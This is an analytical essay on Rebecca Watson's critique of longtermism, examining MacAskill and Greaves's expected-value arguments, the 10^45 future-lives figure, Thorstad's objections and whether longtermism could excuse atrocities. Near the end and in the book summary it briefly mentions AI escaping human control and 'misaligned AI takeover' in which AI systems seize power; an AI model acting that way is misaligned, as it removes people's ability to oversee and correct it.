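# Rebecca Watson's critique of longtermism and William MacAskill

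## Watson's December 2022 video and the ideas it discusses

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of the present day. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, made the popular case for it in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. That December, Rebecca Watson, an American science communicator, criticised the view in a video and posted the transcript on her blog, Skepchick, as *How Reasonable Philosophies Led to FTX’s Crypto Scam Collapsing*. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had gone bankrupt the month before, and its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the main funders of longtermist work. Watson argues that longtermism and two related ideas, effective altruism and utilitarianism, are each reasonable in a mild form but become dangerous when someone combines them and takes them to extremes.

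Watson became known in the skeptic movement, a loose network of conferences, blogs and podcasts that test claims about subjects such as psychics and quack medicine. By her account on Skepchick, she was one of a handful of women at her first skeptics' conference, in Las Vegas, and produced a nude calendar with some of the others to pay for more women to attend. Skepchick began as a place to sell the calendar. According to its *About Us* page, she founded it in 2005 to discuss science and skepticism from a woman's perspective. By about 2012 it headed a network of sister blogs with dozens of writers. Watson also co-hosted the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe for nine years. When she left in December 2014, it had more than 150,000 listeners a week, according to Skepchick's *Why I’ve Left SGU*. In a 2011 video, she said "Guys, don't do that" about a man who had propositioned her in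 a hotel lift during an atheist conference. Years of threats followed, and Forester, in a university thesis, treats the remark as the start of the movement's quarrel over sexism. Watson closed the blog network in January 2023, a month after the video on longtermism. Her YouTube channel now has about 263,000 subscribers and 42 million views.

### Three ideas, and Watson's versions of them

Effective altruism is a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, launched the movement's first organisation, Giving What We Can, in 2009 to persuade people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Members compare causes by how much good could come of working on a problem, how solvable it is, and how little money and effort already goes to it (Bajekal, 2022, *Want to Do More Good?*). Watson's definition,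 "critically evaluating our charity" and finding the best way to do the most good, is close to the standard one. Her example is research suggesting that the best way to help people out of poverty is simply to give them money.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. A large enough gain to some people can therefore outweigh a loss to others, and even the second-best act is, strictly, wrong. Watson defines utilitarianism as "the philosophy of maximizing happiness", which keeps the requirement to maximize. She then says she believes that actions are moral if they increase happiness and wellbeing in herself and others, which is a much looser standard. An act can meet it while falling far short of the maximum, so someone who believes only this can do a few good deeds and stop. Watson says she is not ardently committed to any one philosophy,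 and it is doubtful whether she was ever a utilitarian in the strict sense.

Effective altruism does not require anyone to be a utilitarian either. A person can try to do the most good with a tenth of their income and still think that other people's rights limit how they may do it. But effective altruism strongly resembles utilitarianism. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes the movement as a "utilitarianism-inspired philanthropic programme". Émile Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, notes that when the early members voted on a name, one of the options they didn't choose was "Effective Utilitarian Community".

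Longtermism is the least clearly defined of the three terms, partly because of MacAskill. In a 2019 post on the movement's online forum, which Torres quotes, he considered two loose definitions. The first was an ethical view "particularly concerned with ensuring long-run outcomes go well". The second was the view that long-run outcomes are what we should be *most* concerned about. He thought the second view was probably right but preferred the first as a definition, because it appealed to more of the public and because most of what he wanted would follow if people accepted it. Philosophers now use the term "strong longtermism" for a claim close to the second, that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today.

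Watson summarizes longtermism as the view that "we should prioritize humanity's future", which could mean either the mild or the strong version. She attacks the strong version, although the view she says she once held is the mild one, and she does not point out the change. This would be a serious fault if she had invented the strong version, but MacAskill's forum post shows that he leaned towards it himself. Her criticism still applies less directly to someone who accepts only the book's definition.

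Her private longtermism also included two hopes that aren't part of the definition. She looked forward to people settling other planets, so that humanity would not die out because of "one stupid meteor or something", and to uploading human minds to computers, "I guess because I don't want to die". The second is a wish for personal immortality, and someone could care a great deal about people in the year 3000 without sharing it.

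### The book's case and its launch

The argument of *What We Owe the Future* consists of three claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can improve their lives. MacAskill addresses them in turn in his New York Times essay, *The Case for Longtermism*. For the first, he imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hike. If a child later cuts herself on the pieces, he argues, the harm is just as bad whether it happens in a week or in a century.

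To support the second claim, MacAskill assumes that humanity will last about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and that the population will fall to a tenth of its present size. He means these assumptions to be cautious. With some 800 million people alive at any time, humans would live a total of 800 trillion years over that period. He puts the total so far at roughly four trillion, so 99.5 percent of human life would be still to come.

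MacAskill writes that his biggest reservation was about the third claim, because he wondered what anyone could do for future generations even if they matter. He answers that some events in the coming decades, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence, could settle the whole course of the future. The remedies he lists are fairly practical. They include monitoring wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment, lamps that sterilise the air in a room, and research into the inner workings of AI systems. He denies that any of this means sacrificing the present for the future.

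The argument is modest. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, restated it in the notes to its interview *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022). There, the first premise is only that future people deserve "some degree of moral consideration", and the conclusion is only that helping them is *a* key priority. Even an unfriendly review, PopMatters' *Could Longtermism Cause Short-Term Damage?*, found the three claims "difficult to push back on" before calling the book blind to present needs. Disagreement starts over how much weight the future should get against everything else, which the three claims do not specify.

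Basic Books published the book on 16 August 2022, when publicity was already well under way. The New York Times ran MacAskill's essay on 5 August and made it the cover story of its Sunday opinion section. Four days later the paper released Klein (2022), *Ezra Klein interviews William MacAskill*. Klein's praise also appears on the publisher's page for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), below a line calling the book an instant bestseller. The New Yorker profiled MacAskill the same week in *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), with a standfirst about his followers that read, "Have they seen our threats clearly, or lost their way?" TIME put effective altruism on its cover on 10 August, and Bajekal reported in the magazine that Stephen Fry and Elon Musk had praised the book.

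Sam Harris then released the Making Sense episode *How Much Does the Future Matter?* on 14 August 2022. The physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, offered listeners the book at half price with its episode *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*. The Guardian published Andrew Anthony's interview with MacAskill on 21 August under a headline about 80 trillion people yet to come.

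Torres called all this a "media blitz" and saw calculation in it. Members of the movement also saw calculation in it, but were pleased. One commenter on TW123's *Cover story on EA in Time magazine* (2022), a forum post about the TIME cover, wrote that MacAskill's publicists were "doing a great job". Publishers run similar campaigns for any book they have high hopes for, so this one is weak evidence of anything sinister. It did introduce a very large audience to the mild definition of longtermism just before the movement's best-known donor went bankrupt.

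### What happens in the video

Watson seems to have missed the campaign. In December she described longtermism as "a term I only learned recently". The collapse of FTX prompted the video by making her realise that some people take all three ideas very seriously, with results she found terrifying. "I can thank one con artist for this realization", she says of Bankman-Fried. The video began with a question from Thomas, one of the patrons who fund her work, who asked during a monthly livestream which beliefs she had held a year earlier and was no longer sure about. She answered that she had spent two months wrestling with a set of connected philosophies, and that she had known their limits but had not realised they were "potentially dangerous to all of humanity".

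She explains the three ideas twice. The first explanation is friendly and gives the definitions above, along with an admission, "To be fair, I didn't hold any of these ideas fanatically". The second takes the point of view of someone who "really gets into them" and combines the ideas into one argument. In this version, effective altruism becomes a duty of "committing 100% of our resources to only the ABSOLUTE BEST way" to raise total happiness, which is the utilitarian goal. Under longtermism, nearly all of that happiness lies in a future universe with "GAZILLIONS of people" whose uploaded minds might never die, so nothing else can outweigh it. The best use of charity is therefore whatever brings those people into existence, and she lists space travel, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and body augmentation.

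The two versions differ mostly in the demand to maximise, and the evidence that the movement makes this demand is mixed. Its standard pledge asks for only a tenth of income, and Bajekal counted more than 7,000 people who had signed it. But MacAskill told her that pure moral philosophy leads to the conclusion that someone as privileged as he is should sacrifice all he can for the greater good. His question was how to live with that belief and not "go completely insane". So Watson's extreme version misdescribes how most effective altruists behave, but it fairly describes a principle that their most prominent philosopher says he accepts.

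Her list of technologies is less accurate. MacAskill's essay treats advanced AI chiefly as a hazard that could entrench a dictatorship or escape human control, and it proposes neither settling space nor uploading minds. However, Torres points out that the book suggests digital workers as a way to keep research going, and that when a reader asked MacAskill online about the wellbeing of digital minds, he replied that he had wanted to cover the subject but had run out of room. The futuristic material in Watson's version does have a source in longtermist writing, but a viewer could come away thinking that longtermists mainly want to build these technologies faster.

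Her reconstruction also leaves out the book's third claim. She assumes that present action can secure the enormous future population, and never asks how likely any particular action is to do so.

Watson then turns to the consequences she fears. She argues that the combined philosophy would value a billionaire working to reach Mars above a poor old woman in Mumbai, would excuse the fraud at FTX, and could even justify genocide, given the 10^45 future people in a paper by MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves. "They win every time", she says of those people. She goes on to discuss eugenics and rich men with many children. This part of the video contains the most mockery, mainly of Bankman-Fried, Musk and Jeffrey Epstein. She mentions MacAskill once, in the sentence about the paper, calling him a "longtermist evangelist" and Bankman-Fried's "mentor". The transcript does not mention *What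 We Owe the Future* or Torres, although Torres had been making related criticisms in print for months.

Watson ends the video more mildly, saying that what she has learned has not "DRASTICALLY" changed her beliefs. She still wants people to check whether their charity works, still thinks we should increase happiness "to a moderate degree in real world situations", and would still "love to see humanity spread out across the stars". She has most reconsidered her own hope of living forever, which she now suspects is selfish, and she adds that it might mean sharing eternity with Elon Musk. For now, she will keep caring about the people alive today and the next few generations, a position she calls "midtermism". Her last line is "Moderation in all things, and especially in philosophy and religion."

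## The number 10^45 and the expected-value argument

Watson reaches "They win every time" in four steps: do only the most effective thing, measure effectiveness by total happiness, count future people equally, and conclude that 10^45 of them (a 1 followed by 45 zeros) outweigh anyone alive today. The number comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The number written out in Watson's transcript is different, but at this size the error hardly matters.

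To compare protecting the future with saving lives today, longtermists use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For a project that lowers the risk of human extinction, this comes down to one line:

*expected lives gained = change in the probability of survival × number of future lives*

Watson gives a figure only for the number of future lives. The argument multiplies that number by how much a project changes humanity's chances of survival, so if the project doesn't change them, the product is zero, however many people the galaxy could hold.

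Longtermists do hold some of her other premises. Greaves and MacAskill refuse to discount wellbeing for coming later, and they admit that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. They also measure outcomes by total welfare, but only provisionally. They argue that their conclusion holds on several other views, including some on which it isn't bad if happy people never come to exist. Their reason is that a badly designed superintelligence could ruin the lives of a large population that would exist in any case.

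Watson adds the demand for "100% of our resources". The paper concludes that we "ought to be doing a lot more for the far future", and leaves room for a cap on how much sacrifice morality can require. In a footnote, its authors say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Watson also adds "every time". The paper defends its thesis for a few very important decisions, mainly how to spend money that can go to any cause and which career to choose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise describe the standard case as covering small sets of risks and choices.

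### Where the number comes from

Greaves and MacAskill borrow six scenarios from a researcher named Newberry. Each multiplies how long civilisation might last by the number of lives it could support per century.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
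| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

10^45 is the number of lives in the table's largest scenario, in which conscious software runs throughout the galaxy, at full capacity, for ten trillion years. The number isn't a forecast. It counts a new set of lives in every century, so Watson's description of them as people "who might live forever" is inaccurate.

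*The Case for Strong Longtermism* relies on a figure of 10^24, which is smaller than 10^45 by a factor of a billion trillion. The paper repeats its calculations with a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14 that assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds. Other critics have used the right number. For example, the forum post *A case against strong longtermism* gives 10^24 as the paper's main expectation and still objects to the argument.

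But Watson's choice is less unfair than it looks, because although Greaves and MacAskill don't use 10^45, their method makes it hard to ignore. They say that any reasonable estimate must be substantially higher than 10^24, and that the largest scenario with any chance of happening tends to dominate an expected-value sum. Someone who gives the bottom row of the table a one percent chance has to expect at least 10^43 future lives.

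### The comparison with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill take insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for the best near-term use of money. The nets prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill then estimate what $100 would achieve if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, strengthening health systems against pandemics, or making advanced AI safe.

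| Expected future lives | Asteroids, lives per $100 | Pandemics, lives per $100 | AI safety, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

On the main and low estimates, all three projects beat bednets, mostly by enormous margins. On the restricted estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic spending narrowly. Only AI safety still beats bednets, and its figures have the least support. The authors assume a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one percent of such catastrophes. The first assumption is cautious compared with the surveys they cite, where the median answer was 5 percent. The second rests only on their own judgement, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative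 evidence exists.

The same formula gives a test of Watson's slogan. She sets the future against the whole population of Africa, about 1.4 billion people. Dividing 1.4 billion by the number of future lives gives the change in the probability of survival that would be worth as much as all those present lives:

- with 10^45 future lives, 1.4 × 10^-36
- with 10^24, 1.4 × 10^-15
- with 10^14, 1.4 × 10^-5, or about one in 70,000

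If 10^45 were the expected number of future lives, Watson would be close to right. Nobody could tell a 10^-36 change in the chance of survival from no change at all, so almost any project meant to help the far future could claim to outweigh the lives of everyone on a continent. It could as easily do harm on the same scale. With 10^24, the future lives still outweigh the present ones whenever a project has a real effect on survival. With 10^14, they can fall short. The paper's billion-dollar AI programme improves the odds of survival by one in 100,000, which comes to a billion expected lives, fewer than the 1.4 billion they are weighed against. The formula only compares amounts of good. Whether anyone may kill to obtain the larger amount is a separate question about side constraints, the moral rules that hold even when breaking them would produce more good.

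### Tiny probabilities

Expected-value calculations lead to strange choices when the probability is tiny. Decision theorists call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any guaranteed good. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but a person who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one.

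Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, illustrates the problem. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with fantastic riches. The man doesn't believe him. But as long as the man gives the promise some chance of being true, the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

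Watson uses neither term, but the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder used Pascal's mugging to argue against longtermism in a video on her popular science channel. Like Watson, she ended more mildly, saying that protecting the long-term future makes sense as long as people also protect those alive now.

Greaves and MacAskill treat fanaticism as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, and they make two replies. One draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a good but modest prize for certain. At each step the probability of winning drops very slightly and the prize becomes much bigger, so each step looks like an improvement. But the series ends in a gamble with an enormous prize and almost no chance of winning. Anyone who rejects that last gamble has to say that at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for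 a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call such a view timid and show that it leads to extreme caution in some other cases.

The other reply is that the probabilities aren't so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. By the paper's figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. The reply is weaker for a single donor, because a gift of $10,000 would shift the probability by only one in ten billion, and the authors accept that this may be too small to guide a choice.

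The helmet comparison also omits the chance that the future turns out to be huge, on which the expected benefit depends. One way to arrive at 10^24 expected lives is to give the settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance that the $1 billion averts a catastrophe and that this vast future follows is then about one in 100 million, a hundred times smaller than the cyclist's risk. The argument from timidity is better because it doesn't depend on such figures. But it shows only that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, and Greaves and MacAskill call their conclusion tentative.

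*What We Owe the Future* relies much less on this arithmetic, because the mild longtermism it defends doesn't need the future to outweigh everything else. In Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), a podcast interview from the month after the book's publication, the host asked MacAskill whether people should put everything into whatever scores highest on a very uncertain spreadsheet, and he said no. His advice, which would lead someone to refuse the mugger, was to check such calculations against rules of thumb and to favour projects that look good under many different assumptions, such as reducing the risk of war between great powers.

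### Ignorance of the far future

Another worry is that nobody knows what their actions will do in a thousand years. Some of this ignorance doesn't affect decisions. A trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but nobody has reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill say that funding AI safety is different because it is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. They add that the effects needn't fade with time, since extinction is permanent and an action that prevents it still matters a million years later.

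They also describe a harder case. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. People today may be overlooking something equally important. They answer that it is still rational to act on the best estimates available, with an allowance for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". That is true, but the medieval Christian could have said the same, and it does little to make the estimates more reliable. In a more recent example, MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that people who worried about existential risks used to think nanotechnology was the big one, and that very few do now.

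The paper's more practical reply is to spend money on research into what would help, or to invest it in a fund for later generations to use when they know more. Ignorance would then defeat the argument only if we were nearly certain that nothing useful would ever be found. This seems right, although it supports a more patient programme than the one Watson describes, and the fund would rely on later trustees to spend the money well.

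A remaining objection is that the probabilities are made up. Greaves and MacAskill work out what a sceptic would have to believe to favour bednets over AI safety. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001 percent, that $1 billion would prevent only 0.001 percent of such catastrophes, and that 10^14 people are still to come. AI safety spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but grant that the matter is contentious. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the future, since with 10^24 future people even the sceptic's probabilities give ten million lives saved per $100.

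### Thorstad's objections to the estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that size. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he grants longtermists their ethics, including the value of creating happy people, but argues that their calculations are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad begins with what it means to reduce risk. Bostrom once calculated that if 10^16 people are yet to live, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. That cut is harder to achieve than it sounds, because humanity has to survive every century, not only this one. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to bring the risk per century below about two in a million. Longtermists commonly put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20 percent. Thorstad argues that people alive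 now may be able to lower the risk in their own century but have little control over the risk in the ten-thousandth century.

He then adds background risk, meaning the dangers that would remain after a project had dealt with one. If the risk stays the same in every century, the number of lives at stake is roughly the number of lives per century divided by the risk per century. At 20 percent, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and the 10^14 lives of the Earthbound scenario shrink to 40 billion. In the worked example above, the change in survival probability needed to match 1.4 billion present lives then rises from one in 70,000 to 3.5 percent, far more than any project on the paper's list would achieve.

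Thorstad applies this to a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing extinction by pandemic. One version put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, well below his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. If the background risk is 20 percent and the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a one percent background risk, it is $1,800 to $5,000, still too expensive to compete with those charities.

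This is a problem for people who are very worried about extinction, because the more dangerous they think every century is, the fewer future people they can expect to save by getting through this one. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his tables, so he doesn't recalculate 10^45. But a civilisation that faced a 20 percent risk of extinction each century would have about a one-in-five-billion chance of lasting 10,000 years, and would need far longer than that to fill the galaxy.

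Thorstad's last objection is that the scenarios base future population on how many people a place could hold, while demographers base it on how many children people will have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the two or so that keep a population stable. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. A forecast of birth rates over many centuries deserves plenty of doubt, as he acknowledges, but so does the assumption that people will fill every planet they can reach.

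The usual defence is that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two, it may become so capable, or so widely spread among the stars, that the risk of extinction drops to almost nothing and stays there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He mostly sets it aside in the paper, but discussed it in his 2025 podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*. MacAskill had already conceded how much depends on it, telling Clearer Thinking that a permanent extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year would give civilisation a life expectancy of thousands of years instead of millions. He thought it plausible that a mature civilisation could get the risk much lower, but allowed that there might be a structural reason why it couldn't.

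Greaves and MacAskill's paper has since appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), where the bookseller Abbey's lists it as the second chapter. In December 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defended longtermism against Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that a small chance of lasting safety is enough. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and only a 10 percent chance that humanity would live to reach it after escaping one particular disaster. The value of preventing that disaster then falls by a factor of a hundred, from 10^24 to 10^22, which is still more than the value of bednets.

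The reply's arithmetic is correct, and it is a serious problem for Thorstad. His models show that the future is small if risk stays high or birth rates stay low, but they can't show that the chances of risk falling and birth rates rising are both negligible, and even a modest chance of a vast future is enough to make the expected value large. However, the reply relies on the most optimistic scenario to decide the outcome, so it gives readers who were already uneasy about Pascal's mugger no reason to feel better.

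## Whether longtermism neglects or endangers people alive now

Even if the future is as large as longtermists hope, they might still treat people in the present well. Watson thinks that they wouldn't.

### The woman in Mumbai

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, wrote in 1971 that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. Watson quotes him in her Skepchick transcript and argues that longtermism undoes this impartiality. By her account, if the goal is a future utopia, help should go to whoever is most likely to bring it about. In her example, this makes a billionaire's life worth more than that of a poor old woman in Mumbai.

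"Worth more" can mean more valuable in itself or more useful to others. A hospital that runs short of vaccine in an epidemic might give the first doses to its nurses, because each nurse can go on to treat many patients. Nobody concludes that a nurse's life matters more in itself. Singer's principle is about what a life is worth in itself, and longtermists accept it. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, writes that no life counts for more because of a person's race, sex or nationality, and extends the principle to year of birth. Watson's billionaire could rank above the woman in Mumbai only because he is expected to be more useful to others, like the nurse.

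At least one longtermist has ranked lives by usefulness in a way that comes close to her example. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) points out that curing a child's blindness also affects the people the child later helps, the people they help, and so on. He argues that over a long enough future, these "ripple effects" may matter more than the benefit to the child. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He therefore found it more plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, he gave less priority than before to the suffering of animals on factory farms, because he thought it had few lasting effects.

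Torres reprinted the passage in a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, and suggested that it supports white supremacy. Torres used the term in an academic sense, to mean a system that preserves white people's advantages whether or not anyone in it believes in racial superiority.

The dissertation qualifies the claim. Beckstead says that by "important" he means only good or bad consequences for the world, and he sets aside questions of justice and special obligation. He also says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds extend. In a reply to Torres, Avital Balwit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that other things are far from equal, since donations go further in poor countries. Balwit added that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student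 living on about $20,000 a year.

Torres replied in a long rejoinder that Beckstead's generosity was admirable but irrelevant. Torres argued that a theory is seriously wrong if it implies, even in principle, that we should care more about people in rich countries, whatever practical facts cancel that implication.

Torres is right that the low price of bednets doesn't improve the reasoning. But ranking people by their usefulness isn't unique to longtermism. Anyone who judges acts by all their consequences, as Singer does, has to count the ripple effects, and Singer expects these to favour helping the poor. Crary quotes Singer's view that if humanity is at a turning point, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve its course as almost anything else, and that if it isn't, the help will still have been a good thing.

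Longtermism mainly changes how much of the good an act does comes from helping people alive now. When a doctor treats the woman in Mumbai, her recovery is normally most of the good that the doctor does. If trillions of lives are still to come, the effects on future people could be nearly all of it. Her wellbeing would have the same weight as the billionaire's, but hardly any decision would depend on either. This is a better objection than Watson's, because a longtermist can't answer it by repeating that everyone counts equally. Longtermism also gives the billionaire no special standing. His importance would depend on whether a colony on Mars made humanity safer, and a public health official in Mumbai might well do more for humanity's safety.

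### From large numbers to genocide

Watson also says that the combined philosophy "could literally justify genocide", because the population of Africa is tiny compared with the number of people who might live in the future.

Torres had already published similar warnings. Torres wrote in the Current Affairs essay that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and called it quite possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism* (October 2021). *Understanding “longtermism”* (Torres, August 2022) described it as a quasi-religious worldview built on the hope of enormous numbers of digital people. Watson could have made her argument without knowing these essays, because the step from huge numbers of future people to mass killing is simple.

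Unlike Watson's version, Torres's gives a reason why killing people might help the future. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in which a government considers destroying Germany with nuclear weapons to prevent human extinction. (Häggström supports longtermism and, according to Balwit, resents how Torres used him.) Watson doesn't explain how the death of everyone in Africa would protect future generations, and an attack on that scale would be far more likely to endanger them.

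In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres traces the danger to the idea that failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting one die. Suppose Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy invents something that will prevent a million happy people from being born then. To someone who only adds up wellbeing, both acts are equally bad. So if it is permissible to torture Joey to stop the bomb, it is permissible to torture Suzy too, which Torres finds absurd. This is a good argument against measuring right and wrong by total wellbeing alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks that extra happy lives make the world better but that nobody may torture people to bring them about.

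Balwit mostly defended longtermists themselves, arguing that they took up the subject to reduce suffering, that they work to prevent nuclear war and biological attacks, and that they have written a good deal about the dangers of always following expected value. That may all be true of the people who hold the view now, but it doesn't settle what the view would permit. Balwit called it an open question whether longtermism is more prone to abuse than other ideologies. Crary finds "frighteningly few safeguards" even among the longtermists who oppose violence.

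*The Case for Strong Longtermism* does contain a safeguard. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish between saying that an option has the best expected consequences and saying that people ought to choose it. To get from one to the other, they give a further argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
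2. The most important decisions that people face today meet those conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

This argument doesn't apply to genocide, because genocide violates a serious side constraint. Greaves and MacAskill are thinking of choices between charities or careers, which don't require anyone to violate another person's rights. In a footnote, they ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution turned out to have had good long-term consequences. They think it wouldn't, because a ban on atrocities is plausibly absolute, or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

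The point about alternatives is usually true, but "almost always" allows exceptions, and in those cases only the ban would prevent an atrocity. The ban doesn't come from longtermism, and the same part of the paper gives a reason to worry about it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible morality gives more weight to consequences as the stakes rise. Their example is Kant's view that a person must not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people reject. But longtermists believe the stakes are far higher than almost anyone has supposed, so by this argument they should give consequences more weight than other people do. Greaves and MacAskill say only that comparatively minor constraints can be overridden, and they allow that torture may always be wrong. They don't say where the line falls between a lie and torture, so they leave open whether fraud for a good cause, which lies between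 the two, could be justified.

MacAskill has stated his position more plainly. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, quotes a tweet from 16 August 2022, the day the book came out, in which MacAskill rejected the utilitarian idea that the ends always justify the means and endorsed "moral side-constraints (don’t violate people’s rights!)". After FTX collapsed in November, MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose ends-justify-the-means reasoning, and he attached passages from the book. Watson's later video mentions neither statement. Some philosophers were sceptical, and Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) questioned how a movement with origins in utilitarianism could claim to emphasise common-sense moral constraints.

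Longtermism needs added rules to protect people alive now, because it is a view about which goals deserve priority, not how to pursue them. Someone who wants to end malaria likewise needs a separate reason not to test vaccines on prisoners against their will, and people don't usually count this against malaria research. The problem is more serious for longtermism, partly because higher stakes make breaking the rules easier to justify. Malaria researchers can also find out whether their work succeeded, while nobody alive today will learn whether a sacrifice for the far future achieved its aim.

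But Watson's target is longtermism joined to utilitarianism, and a strict utilitarian can't add a true side constraint. A utilitarian can treat "never kill innocent people" as a very reliable rule, because breaking it nearly always does more harm than good, but must break it when killing would produce the most wellbeing. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) explore how utilitarians might best respond to such cases in *The rights objection*, a chapter of an introduction to utilitarianism. Haydn Belfield points out in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) that such cases are a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong.

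Watson is therefore right that longtermism, combined with strict utilitarianism, would justify genocide if genocide were the best way to protect the future. Utilitarianism alone would also justify killing some people if enough others now alive benefited. Longtermism makes this more dangerous by adding a possible benefit so large that it could seem to excuse almost anything, even on very thin evidence. But Watson names only three living philosophers, MacAskill, Greaves and Singer, and MacAskill had publicly rejected strict utilitarianism.

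### Where the money would go

Side constraints limit what people may do to others but don't require anyone to help, so they don't protect people from neglect. Bramble thinks this is where longtermism is radical. He argues that if we knew how to secure an enormous future, longtermists would have us give up huge amounts for it. People who now lack decent healthcare, education or food would go without help, though nobody would have to harm them.

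Watson's list of futuristic technologies doesn't match the priorities in *What We Owe the Future*. *The Long, Long, Long Run*, Reich and Manuali's critical review of the book, describes MacAskill's concern with "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes impossible to change. His chief example is powerful AI that makes bad values permanent. He also wants to prevent extinction, including by asteroid impact, and to help civilisation recover if it collapses. He therefore advises leaving enough fossil fuel in the ground for survivors to industrialise again.

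AI is on both lists, but MacAskill wants donors to pay for keeping it under control. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that a prevailing approach to improving the future is to reduce the risks of extinction and of "misaligned AI takeover", in which AI systems with the wrong goals seize power. He argues for a complementary effort to make good futures even better.

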